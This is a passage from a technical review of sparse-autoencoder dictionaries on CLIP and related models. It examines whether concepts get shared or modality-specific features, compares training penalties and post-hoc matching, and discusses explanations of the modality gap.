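The size of the tilt can be estimated from *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024). For CLIP on COCO, it gives an average cosine of about 0.3 within each modality and close to 0 between them. The average image and average text therefore have a squared length of about 0.3 each and are roughly at right angles. If $k$ equally active features at right angles supply the average as well as the remaining 0.7 of an embedding's squared length, the image and text versions of one concept have a cosine of

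$$\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{0.3}{0.7\,k}}$$

With eight features this is 0.95, a distance of 0.05, and with one feature it is 0.70, a distance of 0.30. Real activations are unequal, so the distance probably lies between 0.05 and 0.30. It could be larger for a feature that carried more than its share of the average, but an offset alone seems too small to explain distances of 0.4 or 0.5 between typical pairs.

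*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* also reports that centring brings the average cosines within and between modalities to zero. This gives little support to the constant-offset view, because it follows almost automatically from subtracting the means. Once the average image is zero, the average dot product between two random images is also zero, whatever directions the concepts have.

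A better test compares differences between embeddings, which requires no dictionary. If the offset between image and text embeddings is constant, it cancels when one image embedding is subtracted from another. The change in embedding from a dog photograph to a cat photograph should then equal the change from "a dog" to "a cat". *AIR* (2025) compared such changes in CLIP and SigLIP on pairs from six public datasets and found that they align poorly, especially when the two concepts are far apart. This is evidence against a purely constant offset, but it does not establish that one concept has two directions, because the photographs may also show things that the captions leave out.

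### When a caption leaves out most of the image

A caption such as "a man swinging a bat" doesn't mention the grass, the fence or the crowd. The model of Lee and colleagues can't represent such omissions because it uses a shared code. Their simulation includes concepts found in only one modality, but whenever a common concept is present, it appears in both embeddings with the same strength. Grass fits neither case, because captions sometimes mention it, but photographs often show it when the caption doesn't.

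When captions omit things shown in the image, the correlation between an image feature and a text feature falls, even if both represent the same concept. Suppose an image feature fires on every photograph that shows a rare object, and a text feature fires only when the caption mentions it. If captions mention the object in a share $p$ of those cases, and each feature always fires with the same strength, the correlation is about $\sqrt{p}$. The baseball pair's 0.67 would correspond to a mention in 45 per cent of cases, and 0.8 to 64 per cent. Pairs above 0.8 therefore mostly represent things that captions usually mention, such as the main subject of a photograph. This supports Lee and colleagues' case, because the directions still differ for the concepts that CLIP has had the most opportunity to align.

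Omission can also change the learned directions. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained autoencoders on a toy dataset of five concepts, with an average of 1.8 active features per example when the data had 2.0 active concepts. One concept's direction leaked into the other concepts' features when it tended to occur with them, but not when the concepts were uncorrelated. *Feature Hedging* (2025) found similar mixing in dictionaries with too few features, though a strong enough sparsity penalty could prevent it.

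Eight active features per input may well be too few for CLIP. In Lee and colleagues' later experiments with separate dictionaries, the reconstruction error on COCO fell from 0.127 with 16 active features to 0.062 with 64, so even 16 features miss a good deal of what the embeddings contain. With only eight, their image feature for baseball could have absorbed grass, fences and crowds, while the text feature absorbed "player", "bat" and "swinging". Suppose each feature mixes in its three neighbours at half the strength of baseball, with baseball and all six neighbours at right angles to one another. The cosine between the two features is then 1/(1 + 3 × 0.25) = 0.57, close to the measured 0.58, even though images and captions encode baseball itself along the same direction.

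That match is partly luck because the strengths are invented, but it shows that mixing could produce a distance of the right size. Lee and colleagues vary the number of active features in their retrieval tests but not in their distance measurements. They acknowledge that correlation may match concepts less accurately when images and captions are weakly aligned.

COCO's multiple captions per photograph could help separate the effect of modality from the effect of an image and its caption leaving out different things. One could train two text dictionaries, run one caption of each photograph through the first and another caption through the second, and pair the features by correlation. The two captions would also leave out different things, but both would be text. If the paired features were still 0.4 or 0.5 apart, the distances between image and text features would not be evidence that the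 two modalities encode a concept differently.

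## Can a dictionary be made to share features between images and text?

Ordinary sparse autoencoder training doesn't use information about which caption belongs to which image. Several teams have tried to add that information to get one "dog" feature instead of separate ones for images and text. Most add a penalty during training. Others train separate dictionaries and match their features afterwards, or change CLIP itself.

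### The Iso-Energy assumption

Dhimoïla and colleagues start from the fact that many different dictionaries reconstruct the same embeddings about equally well, so reconstruction alone can't single out the right one. They narrow the choice with the assumption behind their modality score, which they call Iso-Energy. For a shared feature $k$,

$$\mathbb{E}_I[z_k^2]=\mathbb{E}_T[z_k^2]$$

A feature that meets this condition has a modality score of exactly 0.5.

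Real captions often break this condition. If 30 per cent of photographs show grass, 6 per cent of captions mention it, and a grass feature always fires at the same strength, its mean squared activation is five times as high on images as on captions. The feature represents grass in both images and captions, but its modality score is 0.83.

Dhimoïla and colleagues turn the assumption into a training term. They scale every sparse code to length 1 and reward the autoencoder when an image and its caption have similar codes:

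$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}-\beta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{p=1}^{b}\cos\big(z(x_p),z(y_p)\big)$$

The first term is the usual reconstruction loss, $b$ is the number of image–caption pairs in the batch, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a photograph activates only an image feature for dogs and its caption activates only a text feature for dogs. Their codes share no features, so the cosine is 0. If both instead activate the same single "dog" feature, the cosine is 1 and the loss is lower by $\beta$.

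The training term is stricter than the Iso-Energy assumption. A feature that fires at 0.5 on a tenth of the images and a tenth of the captions satisfies Iso-Energy even if it never fires on both halves of a matching pair. Such a feature does not improve the training term, which compares codes pair by pair. The training term's success or failure is therefore evidence about the value of using matching pairs, and only indirectly about equal energy.

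### How strong the penalty can be

Dhimoïla and colleagues trained autoencoders on CLIP with $\beta$ between 0.00001 and 0.01. Below 0.0001 the penalty had almost no effect. Above 0.001 the dictionaries always degenerated, with some features firing on every input.

These always-on features are an easy way to satisfy the training term. If an image code and a caption code each have length 1 and share no features, adding a feature that fires at strength $a$ on every input raises their cosine from 0 to $a^2/(1+a^2)$, which is 0.5 for $a=1$ and 0.9 for $a=3$. But the image's code becomes just as similar to the code of any other caption. CLIP's loss prevents this by lowering the similarity of mismatched pairs, which the Iso-Energy penalty does not do.

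An always-on feature that fires equally strongly on both modalities has a modality score of 0.5 and counts as shared, so a rise in the energy of shared features is not enough to show that the penalty works. Dhimoïla and colleagues counted these degenerate features separately. To choose $\beta$, they tried values from 0.000001 to 0.1 and kept the largest one that reduced explained variance by less than 0.05. This gave values of about 0.0001, at which they reported no always-on features. The tolerance of 0.05 therefore partly determines how much sharing the final dictionary has.

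With $\beta$ at 0.0001, taking a pair from no overlap to identical codes lowers the loss by only 0.0001. Yet the penalty increased the reported reconstruction error on CLIP by 0.022, over 200 times as much. An autoencoder that minimised the two terms on the reported scale would not increase the error that much for so small a gain. The most likely explanation is that the training code averages the squared error over CLIP's 512 dimensions while the reported figure sums over them. The increase would then count as about 0.00004 in training. If so, anyone reproducing the method with a summed error would need a much larger $\beta$.

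### Two datasets with known concepts

Dhimoïla and colleagues also tested the penalty on artificial embeddings, where the correct dictionary is known. Each embedding combines one strong marker of its modality with 19 concepts shared by the image and its caption. They set the average similarity of matching pairs to resemble CLIP's on LAION.

The two datasets differ in the cosine between a concept's image direction and its text direction. In one it is only 0.1 above the average cosine of a matching pair, so the correct dictionary has separate image and text features, while in the other it is 0.999, so the correct features are shared. The team scored each trained dictionary by how far its directions are from the true ones and how well its features fire on the same inputs as the true features.

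| Dataset | Penalty | Distance to true directions (lower is better) | Match of activations (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions | No | 0.197 | 0.83 |
| Separate directions | Yes | 0.185 | 0.81 |
| Same direction | No | 0.396 | 0.29 |
| Same direction | Yes | 0.184 | 0.52 |

Without the penalty, the autoencoder learned spurious unimodal features even though each concept had practically the same direction in images and text. This is the best evidence that a missing training constraint can cause the modality split. The autoencoder explained over 99 per cent of the variance in both datasets, so its reconstruction quality did not reveal that the dictionary was wrong.

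With the penalty, the directions were about as accurate as on the first dataset, but the activation match reached only 0.52. The autoencoder had the right number of features and the right number of active features per input, but researchers don't know either number for CLIP.

Where the directions were separate, the penalty did no visible harm. Dhimoïla and colleagues conclude that it does not create shared features where none exist, but this holds only for the penalty weight they used. A strong enough penalty would favour merging any two features that fire on matching pairs. The datasets also leave out intermediate cosines between image and text features. Lee and colleagues measured cosines of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 between matched features, far below the 0.999 in one dataset and probably above the value in the other.

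### Results on six models

The table shows how the penalty affected Dhimoïla and colleagues' matching-pursuit dictionaries. As before, $\rho$ compares how much of the image–caption similarity comes from feature pairs that include at least one shared feature with how much comes from pairs of unimodal features.

| Model | $\rho$ without penalty | $\rho$ with penalty | Increase | Share from unimodal pairs, before and after | Reconstruction error, before and after |
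|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.33 | 4.23 | 12.9 times | 75% → 19% | 0.141 → 0.163 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 1.57 | 4.09 | 2.6 times | 39% → 20% | 0.207 → 0.213 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 4.07 | 16.02 | 3.9 times | 20% → 6% | 0.246 → 0.257 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 8.74 | 16.58 | 1.9 times | 10% → 6% | 0.244 → 0.253 |
| SigLIP | 1.37 | 2.18 | 1.6 times | 42% → 31% | 0.212 → 0.214 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.71 | 1.48 | 2.1 times | 58% → 40% | 0.115 → 0.115 |

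Contrary to the paper's claim, $\rho$ rises by more than an order of magnitude only on the smaller CLIP model. On the other models it rises between 1.6 and 3.9 times. Pairs of unimodal features still contribute 40 per cent of the alignment on SigLIP2, despite the paper's suggestion that shared features account for almost all of it in every model.

Reconstruction gets only slightly worse in five of the six models. The smaller CLIP model has both the largest increase in $\rho$ and the largest increase in error, about 16 per cent, so it gained some of its sharing by reconstructing the embeddings less accurately.

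The increase in $\rho$ is less impressive than it looks because the training penalty acts almost directly on it. The penalty encourages the same products of activations that make up a shared feature's bridge with itself, apart from how the codes are scaled. Since the bridge total is roughly fixed, a larger contribution from shared features leaves less for the rest. Recall is a more independent check. For the smaller CLIP model, removing the unimodal features lowers recall@1 by 0.125 if the dictionary was trained with the penalty and by 0.224 if it was trained without it. This is a real improvement, but some unimodal features evidently still help to match images with captions.

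On CLIP with 64 features per dimension, adding the penalty to matching pursuit raised $\rho$ from 1.13 to 2.69. Switching from matching pursuit to BatchTopK, without the penalty, raised it about as much, to 2.71. Dhimoïla and colleagues report results for the penalty only with matching pursuit, so it is unclear whether it would help the BatchTopK dictionaries in which Papadimitriou and colleagues found the split.

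### Group sparsity

A different penalty comes from *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*. As Lee and colleagues write it, the training loss for each matching pair gains the term

$$\lambda\sum_j\sqrt{z_j(x)^2+z_j(y)^2}$$

For each feature, the penalty term takes the square root of the sum of its squared activations on the image and the caption, then adds up the results across features. If one "dog" feature fires at 0.6 on both, it contributes $\sqrt{0.36+0.36}=0.85$. If an image feature fires at 0.6 on the photograph and a separate text feature fires at 0.6 on the caption, they contribute 0.6 each, for a total of 1.2, so sharing one feature reduces the penalty by 29 per cent.

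Every activation adds to this penalty, so unlike the Iso-Energy term, it does not favor always-on features. But like the sparsity penalty of a ReLU autoencoder, it also falls when activations shrink, so a large $\lambda$ pushes features towards not firing at all.

Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, apply the same mathematical form to different groups. They train one dictionary for both images and text on the inner layers of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images. In this model, an image is a set of patches and a text is a set of tokens (words or pieces of words). They observed that a feature for a park bench might also fire on patches of grass, so they group the patches into regions using the patches' positions in the image and the model's attention between them. One penalty encourages a feature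 to fire on all of a region or none of it, and a second discourages it from firing across several regions.

Both penalties act only on images. The argument is that a feature with a muddled meaning in images can't share a clear meaning with text, so making its image meaning clearer should help. The measured gains are modest. The overlap between features and image regions rose from 0.516 to 0.594 at layer 15, and the share of features with consistent explanations in images and text rose by 4.3 per cent at layer 5. The second figure is less certain because two language models wrote and compared the explanations. The method offers little guidance for CLIP's final embeddings, where each image has a single vector and no patches to group.

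### What merging two directions costs

Lee and colleagues object that penalties of this kind increase agreement between codes but worsen reconstruction. Their Propositions 1 and 2 concern a single concept whose image and text directions have cosine $c$, and an autoencoder that may use only one feature per input.

Two features reconstruct both directions exactly. The best single feature lies halfway between them and loses a share $(1-c)/2$ of the concept's energy in each modality. For the baseball pair, with a cosine of 0.58, the loss is 21 per cent. A penalty makes the single feature preferable only when its weight passes a threshold. For the Iso-Energy term, as Lee and colleagues write it, this threshold is

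$$\beta^*=\frac{2(1-c)}{1+c}$$

which is 0.53 for the baseball pair. Below it, the best dictionary keeps two features, and above it the best dictionary has one. For the group-sparse loss, with a concept of strength 1, the equivalent threshold is 0.57. A second threshold follows at 1.26, beyond which the cheapest solution is for neither feature to fire. The useful range for $\lambda$ is therefore narrow, and it depends on the cosine, which differs from concept to concept.

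| Penalty weight, baseball pair | Iso-Energy: best dictionary | Group-sparse: best dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Two features, no error | Two features, no error |
| 1.0 | One feature, 21% of energy lost | One feature, 21% of energy lost |
| 1.5 | One feature, 21% of energy lost | No active feature, everything lost |

The algebra is correct, but like Corollary 1 it allows only one active feature per input, so it doesn't establish that sharing must lose this much in CLIP. With a modality marker as a second feature, a shared "dog" feature loses nothing if image and text directions differ in the same way for every concept. The two codes then overlap, so even a tiny penalty would favour sharing. The 21 per cent loss is real only if the difference varies between concepts, or if the autoencoder has too few active features to correct for it.

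The weight of about 0.0001 that Dhimoïla and colleagues used is also hard to reconcile with a threshold of 0.53. If their training code averages the error over 512 dimensions, the threshold on their scale is about 0.001, which is ten times the weight they used and about where always-on features appeared. At 0.0001, the formula would merge only directions with a cosine above about 0.95. These figures are approximate, because Lee and colleagues leave out the scaling of codes to length 1. Still, they suggest that the penalty, at the weight used, mostly affects which of several dictionaries with nearly equal reconstruction error training finds, and rarely merges distant directions. This would explain why error increased only slightly in five of the six models.

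Lee and colleagues tested the trade-off on artificial embeddings in which the image and text directions of each concept had a cosine of 0.5. Raising the Iso-Energy weight made the codes agree better but recovered the true directions less accurately. Raising the group-sparse weight eventually made both worse, as Proposition 1 predicts. These results do not contradict Dhimoïla and colleagues' own test, in which the penalty was harmless at the single weight they used.

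### Matching features after training

If a concept has two directions, a method can keep both and record that they belong together. Lee and colleagues do this with separate image and text dictionaries, trained without a penalty. They correlate the features as in their distance measurements, then use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. They renumber the text features to match, so that feature 12 in one dictionary is paired with feature 12 in the other. Renumbering doesn't change the directions, so reconstruction is as good as before.

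The highest total correlation does not always give the most sensible pairs. Suppose the image feature "baseball" has a correlation of 0.67 with the text feature "baseball player" and 0.50 with "audience", while the image feature "crowd" has a correlation of 0.60 with "baseball player" and 0.10 with "audience". Pairing baseball with baseball player and crowd with audience gives a total of 0.77. Pairing baseball with audience and crowd with baseball player gives 1.10, so the algorithm chooses those pairs.

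The algorithm also pairs every feature it can, even one for something captions never mention, such as a badly cropped edge. Lee and colleagues included concepts found in only one modality in their artificial data, but their measures of direction recovery and feature alignment cover only concepts shared by both. A false pairing of an image-only feature would therefore not show up in those scores.

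An intermediate design, *VL-SAE* (Shen and colleagues, 2025), has one encoder for both modalities but separate decoders for images and text. A single "dog" feature can fire on both a photograph and a caption but use a different direction to reconstruct each. This avoids the loss in Lee and colleagues' propositions, which assume one direction per feature. *VL-SAE* gives features the same numbering in both modalities during training, whereas Lee and colleagues match the numbering afterwards.

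The most radical option is to train the model and its sparse features together, as *Sparse CLIP* does. Its loss covers mismatched pairs as well as matching ones, so features that are always active don't help reduce it. This produces a new model whose features are mostly shared between images and text. This shows that a space of shared features can support image–caption matching, but not that the original CLIP already contains such features.

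### Retrieval with sparse codes

Lee and colleagues compared the penalties with their own method on CLIP ViT-B/32. They trained every dictionary on about 2.8 million image–caption pairs from CC3M, using TopK with 32 active features per input and the same total number of parameters. They matched images with captions by comparing the sparse codes directly, without reconstructing the embeddings. The table gives recall@1 on COCO and accuracy at picking the right class name for ImageNet images.

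| Method | Reconstruction error, COCO | Image to text, recall@1 | Text to image, recall@1 | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared dictionary | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| Shared, with Iso-Energy penalty | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| Shared, with group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Separate dictionaries, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate dictionaries, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

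Separate dictionaries fail completely before matching because features with the same index in the two dictionaries are unrelated. After matching, they have more than twice the recall of any shared dictionary on COCO and come second on ImageNet.

The Iso-Energy penalty made retrieval slightly worse, though the difference is within the variation between runs. This seems to contradict Dhimoïla and colleagues, whose penalty increased sharing on the same CLIP model. One reason the results can differ is that Dhimoïla and colleagues compare rebuilt embeddings, while the other team compares codes. When rebuilt embeddings are compared, every pair of features contributes in proportion to the cosine between their directions, as in the Bridge Score. Comparing codes counts a feature only when it fires on both inputs.

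In the earlier example of dogs and boats, the two dog features fire at 0.8 and 0.5. The rebuilt embeddings have a dot product of 0.20, but the codes have a dot product of 0. A dictionary that splits every concept by modality can therefore do very well on a test that compares rebuilt embeddings and fail one that compares codes. If Lee and colleagues' method pairs the two dog features, their codes have a dot product of 0.40, which is what the rebuilt embeddings would have if the two feature directions were identical.

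The absolute scores show the same difference. In Dhimoïla and colleagues' measurements, CLIP ViT-B/32 reaches 60 per cent on ImageNet, and 35 per cent with embeddings rebuilt from one of their dictionaries. The best codes in Lee and colleagues' comparison reach 26.6 per cent. Sharing features in this way makes the codes comparable but loses much of the information CLIP encodes.

The versions of the penalty may differ too. Lee and colleagues added it to a TopK autoencoder, while Dhimoïla and colleagues developed it for matching pursuit and chose its weight by a sweep. The reconstruction error barely changed in the TopK version, as would happen if the penalty were too weak to have much effect. The result is good evidence that the Iso-Energy penalty doesn't automatically work in another autoencoder, but weaker evidence that a well-tuned version would fail.

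The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of training two dictionaries from the benefit of matching. The plain shared dictionary had no information about which captions belong to which images, while the matched dictionaries used all the training pairs. Lee and colleagues could have applied the same matching to the shared dictionary, pairing its image-only features with its text-only ones. If that closed most of the gap, separate training would matter less than the results suggest.

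### Where the advantage shrinks

Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with other models and other numbers of active features. Each cell lists the results for the shared dictionary without a penalty, the shared dictionary with the group-sparse penalty, and the matched dictionaries, in that order.

| Setting | Image to text on COCO, recall@1 | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, 16 active features | 3.0 / 5.1 / 13.3% | 12.6 / 20.3 / 22.9% |
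| CLIP ViT-B/32, 64 active features | 9.8 / 11.8 / 11.2% | 15.0 / 33.0 / 19.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, 32 active features | 8.9 / 10.1 / 21.0% | 18.7 / 34.3 / 29.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 32 active features | 18.2 / 14.2 / 22.6% | 38.9 / 45.0 / 35.9% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, 32 active features | 26.5 / 23.7 / 27.4% | 50.9 / 53.9 / 42.4% |

Matching afterwards leads by a wide margin on COCO with the smaller models and few active features. With 64 active features, the group-sparse penalty does slightly better on image-to-text recall@1, but matching is still better from text to image. On the larger OpenCLIP model, the matched dictionaries lead the plain shared one by less than a percentage point, within the variation between runs. Lee and colleagues overstate the advantage when they describe it as holding across all their setups.

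The ranking is different on ImageNet, where the group-sparse penalty does best in every row except the one with 16 active features. On both larger models, even the plain shared dictionary does better than the matched ones. Matching may do worse on ImageNet because many of its 1,000 classes are specific breeds or objects, and rare features are the hardest to pair reliably by correlation, but the paper does not test this directly.

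With no penalty and no matching, the plain shared dictionary's recall@1 on COCO rises from 6.1 per cent for the smaller CLIP model to 26.5 per cent for the larger OpenCLIP model, so its image and caption codes must have far more useful overlap in the larger model. The values of $\rho$ without a penalty are also lowest for the smaller CLIP model and highest for the larger OpenCLIP one, although the two teams used different autoencoders. How far a dictionary splits evidently depends on the model as well as the training method.

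### Steering with shared features

Shared features should also make it possible to edit an image embedding using words. Lee and colleagues tested this with the 80 object categories in COCO. For each category, they found the text feature whose average activation differed most between captions that mention the object and captions that don't. They then added the direction of that feature's partner in the image dictionary to the embeddings of 100 photographs without the object. If this works, the photographs nearest to the altered embedding should contain the object. The matched dictionaries did best on both ranking measures.

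This is a stricter test of the pairing than correlation, because a wrong partner would steer towards the wrong photographs. But it puts a split dictionary at a disadvantage. The feature most associated with captions about dogs will often be text-only, so adding its direction moves an image towards text instead of towards dogs. The result shows that image directions are better than text directions for editing images and that the matching can find suitable ones, but not that the image and text directions stand for exactly the same concept.

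Dhimoïla and colleagues tried a similar operation with their shared features. A user might search with a photograph of a ruby and the words "not red but blue", hoping to find a sapphire. The usual method adds the embedding of the words to that of the photograph, then finds the photograph nearest the sum. But the words also bring in features that mark them as text, so the sum resembles neither an image nor a caption. The team instead added only the words' shared features.

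On FashionIQ, a dataset of clothing photographs with descriptions of how one item differs from another, this raised recall from 0.681 to 0.683 for the smaller CLIP model and from 0.794 to 0.812 for SigLIP, the largest gain among the six models. The clearer benefit was that the altered embeddings looked more like those of real images. For SigLIP2, a nearest-neighbour classifier could tell them from image embeddings 99 per cent of the time with the usual method and 61 per cent with shared features only, where 50 per cent is chance. So the shared features contain the information the search needs and little that identifies the words as text. The paper compares this method with ordinary addition, not with a dictionary trained without the penalty, so the penalty's own contribution is unknown.

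### Discovered or imposed?

The rise in $\rho$ is weak evidence that CLIP itself has shared features, because the penalty acts on $\rho$ almost directly and could raise it whatever CLIP is like. Changes that the penalty does not target are stronger evidence. In all six models, Dhimoïla and colleagues found that the penalty brought a feature's direction closer to its firing pattern. For CLIP ViT-B/32, their score for this agreement rose from 0.85 to 0.92. The unimodal features that pointed to the wrong modality also almost disappeared. Merely relabelling features as shared would not explain this, since the penalty cannot act directly on a feature that fires on only one modality.

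The penalty made the dictionaries less reproducible, which is evidence against it. Dhimoïla and colleagues introduced the Iso-Energy assumption partly to guide training towards more stable solutions. If the penalty helped the autoencoder find structure that CLIP really has, different starting weights should lead to more similar dictionaries. With the penalty, the average distance between dictionaries from different seeds rose from 0.15 to 0.22 at eight features per dimension, and from 0.26 to 0.32 at 64.

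Reconstruction quality cannot be used to choose between the two views, because dictionaries with more and less sharing explain nearly the same variance. On the smaller CLIP model, explained variance fell from 0.859 to 0.837, so some of the shared features may be compromises between an image direction and a text direction. On SigLIP2, the penalty did not change the error at the strength used, and two-fifths of the image–caption similarity still came from pairs of unimodal features.

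## Do unimodal features account for the modality gap?

Unimodal features fire on only images or only text, and the modality gap separates image embeddings from text embeddings, so the features are a natural explanation for the gap. Dhimoïla and colleagues claim that these features "fully explain" it. Their main evidence is that most of the gap disappears when they delete the unimodal features from reconstructed embeddings. This test can show what the gap consists of in a trained model, but not why training produces it. Researchers have mostly studied that question without dictionaries.

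### Why training leaves a gap

Liang and colleagues traced the gap to the starting weights. An untrained encoder maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and two encoders with different random weights have different cones, so images and texts are apart before training begins. They argued that the contrastive loss then keeps them apart. In a test that included some mismatched pairs, moving the two modalities towards each other raised the loss, but only at a low temperature. The effect disappeared when they removed the mismatched pairs.

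Later experiments suggest that the starting weights are not the main cause. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, trained models that began with no gap, and one emerged anyway. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, used only one modality. They made two randomly rotated, cropped and noisy versions of each image of a handwritten digit and gave one to each of two encoders with identical starting weights. With the temperature fixed at 0.01, roughly the value that CLIP reaches, the encoders' average embeddings ended up 0.75 apart, and a linear classifier always identified which encoder had produced an embedding. At a temperature of 0.09, the distance was only 0.07. Mager and colleagues also cite earlier work by Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe, who concluded that neither the starting weights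 nor differences between the kinds of data cause the gap, and found no gap in low-dimensional spaces.

The loss partly explains why temperature matters. At a temperature of 1, the loss keeps falling as the right caption's lead in cosine similarity over the other captions grows, and the largest lead requires an image and its caption to have the same embedding. At 0.01, a lead of about 0.15 already brings the loss close to zero, so there is little pressure to bring the pair any closer.

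Mager and colleagues argue that a low temperature also creates the gap. If a wrong caption has a cosine 0.05 higher than the right one, the loss for that image at a temperature of 0.01 is about 0.05/0.01 = 5. A model that cannot correct the ranking can still halve the loss by halving the differences between cosines. When the cosines are nearly equal, the captions form a tight cluster at some distance from the image.

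One way to shrink the differences between cosines is to give every embedding a constant component. If a constant vector makes up a share $s$ of each embedding's squared length and the remaining content is orthogonal to it, every difference between cosines is $1-s$ times what it would be for the content alone. This has the same effect as raising the temperature from $\tau$ to $\tau/(1-s)$. In CLIP, the average cosine between two random COCO images is about 0.3, which suggests that $s$ is about 0.3 and would raise the temperature from 0.01 to about 0.014. But the differences would shrink just as much if images and texts shared one constant vector. This explains why embeddings would have a large average, but not why the average would differ between images and texts. There may be nothing that pushes separate encoders toward the same vector.

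To remove the gap, Mager and colleagues swapped the image and its caption in a fraction of the pairs in each batch, so that the negatives include some image-image and text-text pairs. If the modalities lie far apart, a swapped caption is closer to other captions than to its own image, and the loss is high. They tested this by fine-tuning CLIP ViT-B/16 on COCO.

| Training on COCO | Difference in means | Image-to-text recall@1 | ImageNet accuracy |
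|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss, low temperature | 0.88 | 75.8% | 51.9% |
| Usual loss, temperature raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 49.7% | 15.5% |
| 1% of pairs swapped | 0.12 | 75.8% | 54.0% |
| 50% of pairs swapped | 0.05 | 75.2% | 46.3% |

Raising the temperature closes the gap but ruins retrieval. Swapping 1 per cent of the pairs removes most of the gap and leaves recall unchanged, so a model can match images with captions just as well without a large gap.

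Schrodi and colleagues attribute the gap instead to information imbalance. A caption describes only a small part of what a photograph shows, and the image encoder has no information about which part. They made a dataset of digits that vary in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour, and changed how many of these attributes the captions listed while keeping the images the same. They also trained CLIP models on 12 million web images with altered captions. They conclude that the imbalance is the main cause of the gap, which is a by-product of how the model handles its uncertainty about the match.

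The digit experiment of Mager and colleagues is evidence against information imbalance being a necessary cause of the gap, because neither version of a digit systematically holds more information than the other. But the two versions are cropped and distorted differently, so each encoder has incomplete information about which inputs match. Perhaps this uncertainty produces the gap, and brief captions are one source of uncertainty. This would also fit the low-temperature argument, since a model that cannot determine which caption is right does best when the likely captions have similar cosines with the image.

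### How features add up to the gap

None of these accounts mentions sparse features, but a simple identity connects them to the gap. An autoencoder reconstructs each embedding as a weighted sum of feature directions, so the average reconstruction is the same sum with average activations as weights. Subtracting the average reconstructed text from the average reconstructed image gives

$$\hat\mu_I-\hat\mu_T=\sum_i\big(\mathbb{E}_I[z_i]-\mathbb{E}_T[z_i]\big)\,d_i$$

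Here $\hat\mu_I$ and $\hat\mu_T$ are the average reconstructions of images and texts, $\mathbb{E}_I[z_i]$ and $\mathbb{E}_T[z_i]$ are feature $i$'s mean activations on images and on texts, and $d_i$ is its direction. Any constant that the autoencoder adds to every reconstruction cancels out. A feature with the same mean activation on both modalities contributes nothing to the gap. So for any dictionary, if the reconstructions have a gap, some features must have different mean activations on images and texts.

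The identity does not determine which features those are. If an image marker fires at 0.54 on every image, it gives the average image a component of 0.54 along the marker's direction. A dictionary without a marker could produce the same component if each image activated 20 concept features at 0.18 and each feature had a cosine of 0.15 with that direction, since 20 × 0.18 × 0.15 = 0.54. The whole offset would then come from a small tilt in every concept feature, and no single feature would account for much of it.

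Rare unimodal features add little to the difference between the image and text means unless their contributions point in a similar direction. Suppose a dictionary has an image marker and a text marker that are orthogonal and fire at 0.6 on every input of their modality. These markers put the means 0.849 apart. Suppose it also has 100 concepts, each with an image feature and a text feature that have a cosine of 0.5 and fire at 0.15 on 2 per cent of the inputs of their modality. If the concepts are orthogonal to the markers and to one another, their features add a difference of only 0.03, orthogonal to the one from the markers, which increases the total distance by about 0.0005. A dictionary can therefore split every concept by modality while the markers account for nearly all the difference in means.

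A shared feature can also contribute to the modality gap. If it fires at 0.5 on 10 per cent of images and at 0.25 on 40 per cent of captions, its mean squared activation is 0.025 on both, so its modality score is exactly 0.5 in the version that Dhimoïla and colleagues use. But its mean activation is 0.05 on images and 0.10 on captions, so it moves the average caption further along its direction than the average image. Features count as shared at any score from 0.05 to 0.95, which allows much larger differences in mean activation.

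### Near copies of one direction

Dhimoïla and colleagues found near-identical, high-energy unimodal features in their matching-pursuit dictionaries, and these features behave like the markers in these examples. The text-only copies have an average cosine of 0.96, so together they act much like a single constant vector for text. The researchers found this pattern in all the models they tested and all their matching-pursuit dictionaries.

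The copies may partly come from matching pursuit. Dhimoïla and colleagues note that it can learn duplicates of a strong feature because nothing in it discourages two features from pointing in nearly the same direction. In their TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries for CLIP, no two features had a cosine above about 0.55. Those dictionaries must represent the offset some other way, perhaps with single markers or with tilted concept features. The team ran the full set of gap-removal tests only on matching-pursuit dictionaries, so it is unclear how far the result applies to other dictionaries.

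The copies also differ in content. The team looked at the inputs that most activate individual features. They could not interpret some of the strong copies, but others had a clear theme. Among the strong image-only features, one responds to electronic devices, one to covers and one to logos. Among the strong text-only features, two respond to news and one to what the team calls "scam influencers". A text written like a news report probably activates the news version of the text marker. The small part that distinguishes the copies therefore carries information about the input, so the offset is not quite constant.

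The weaker image-only features include ones for sports, famous people, covers and badly cropped pictures. The weaker text-only features include ones for traditional holidays, cover art and lists of names, and one for ink cartridges and birthdays that also fires weakly on similar images.

Bad cropping is a good example of modality-specific information, since a caption would rarely mention it. The other examples are less convincing. Captions do mention sports, and an image feature for covers and a text feature for cover art look like one concept split in two, as do an image feature for famous people and a text feature for lists of names. These pairs are based on short labels for a few examples, and Dhimoïla and colleagues do not report whether the features fire on matching inputs. Still, the pairs are a reason to doubt that unimodal features contain only modality-specific information, even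 in dictionaries trained to share features across modalities.

### Deleting the unimodal features

For the removal test, Dhimoïla and colleagues encoded each embedding, set the activations of all its unimodal features to zero and rebuilt it from the remaining features. They compared this with centring the reconstructed images and texts separately. The table gives the results on LAION for dictionaries trained with their Iso-Energy penalty.

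| Model | Difference in means, full reconstruction | After removal | After centring | Recall@1, full reconstruction | After removal | After centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
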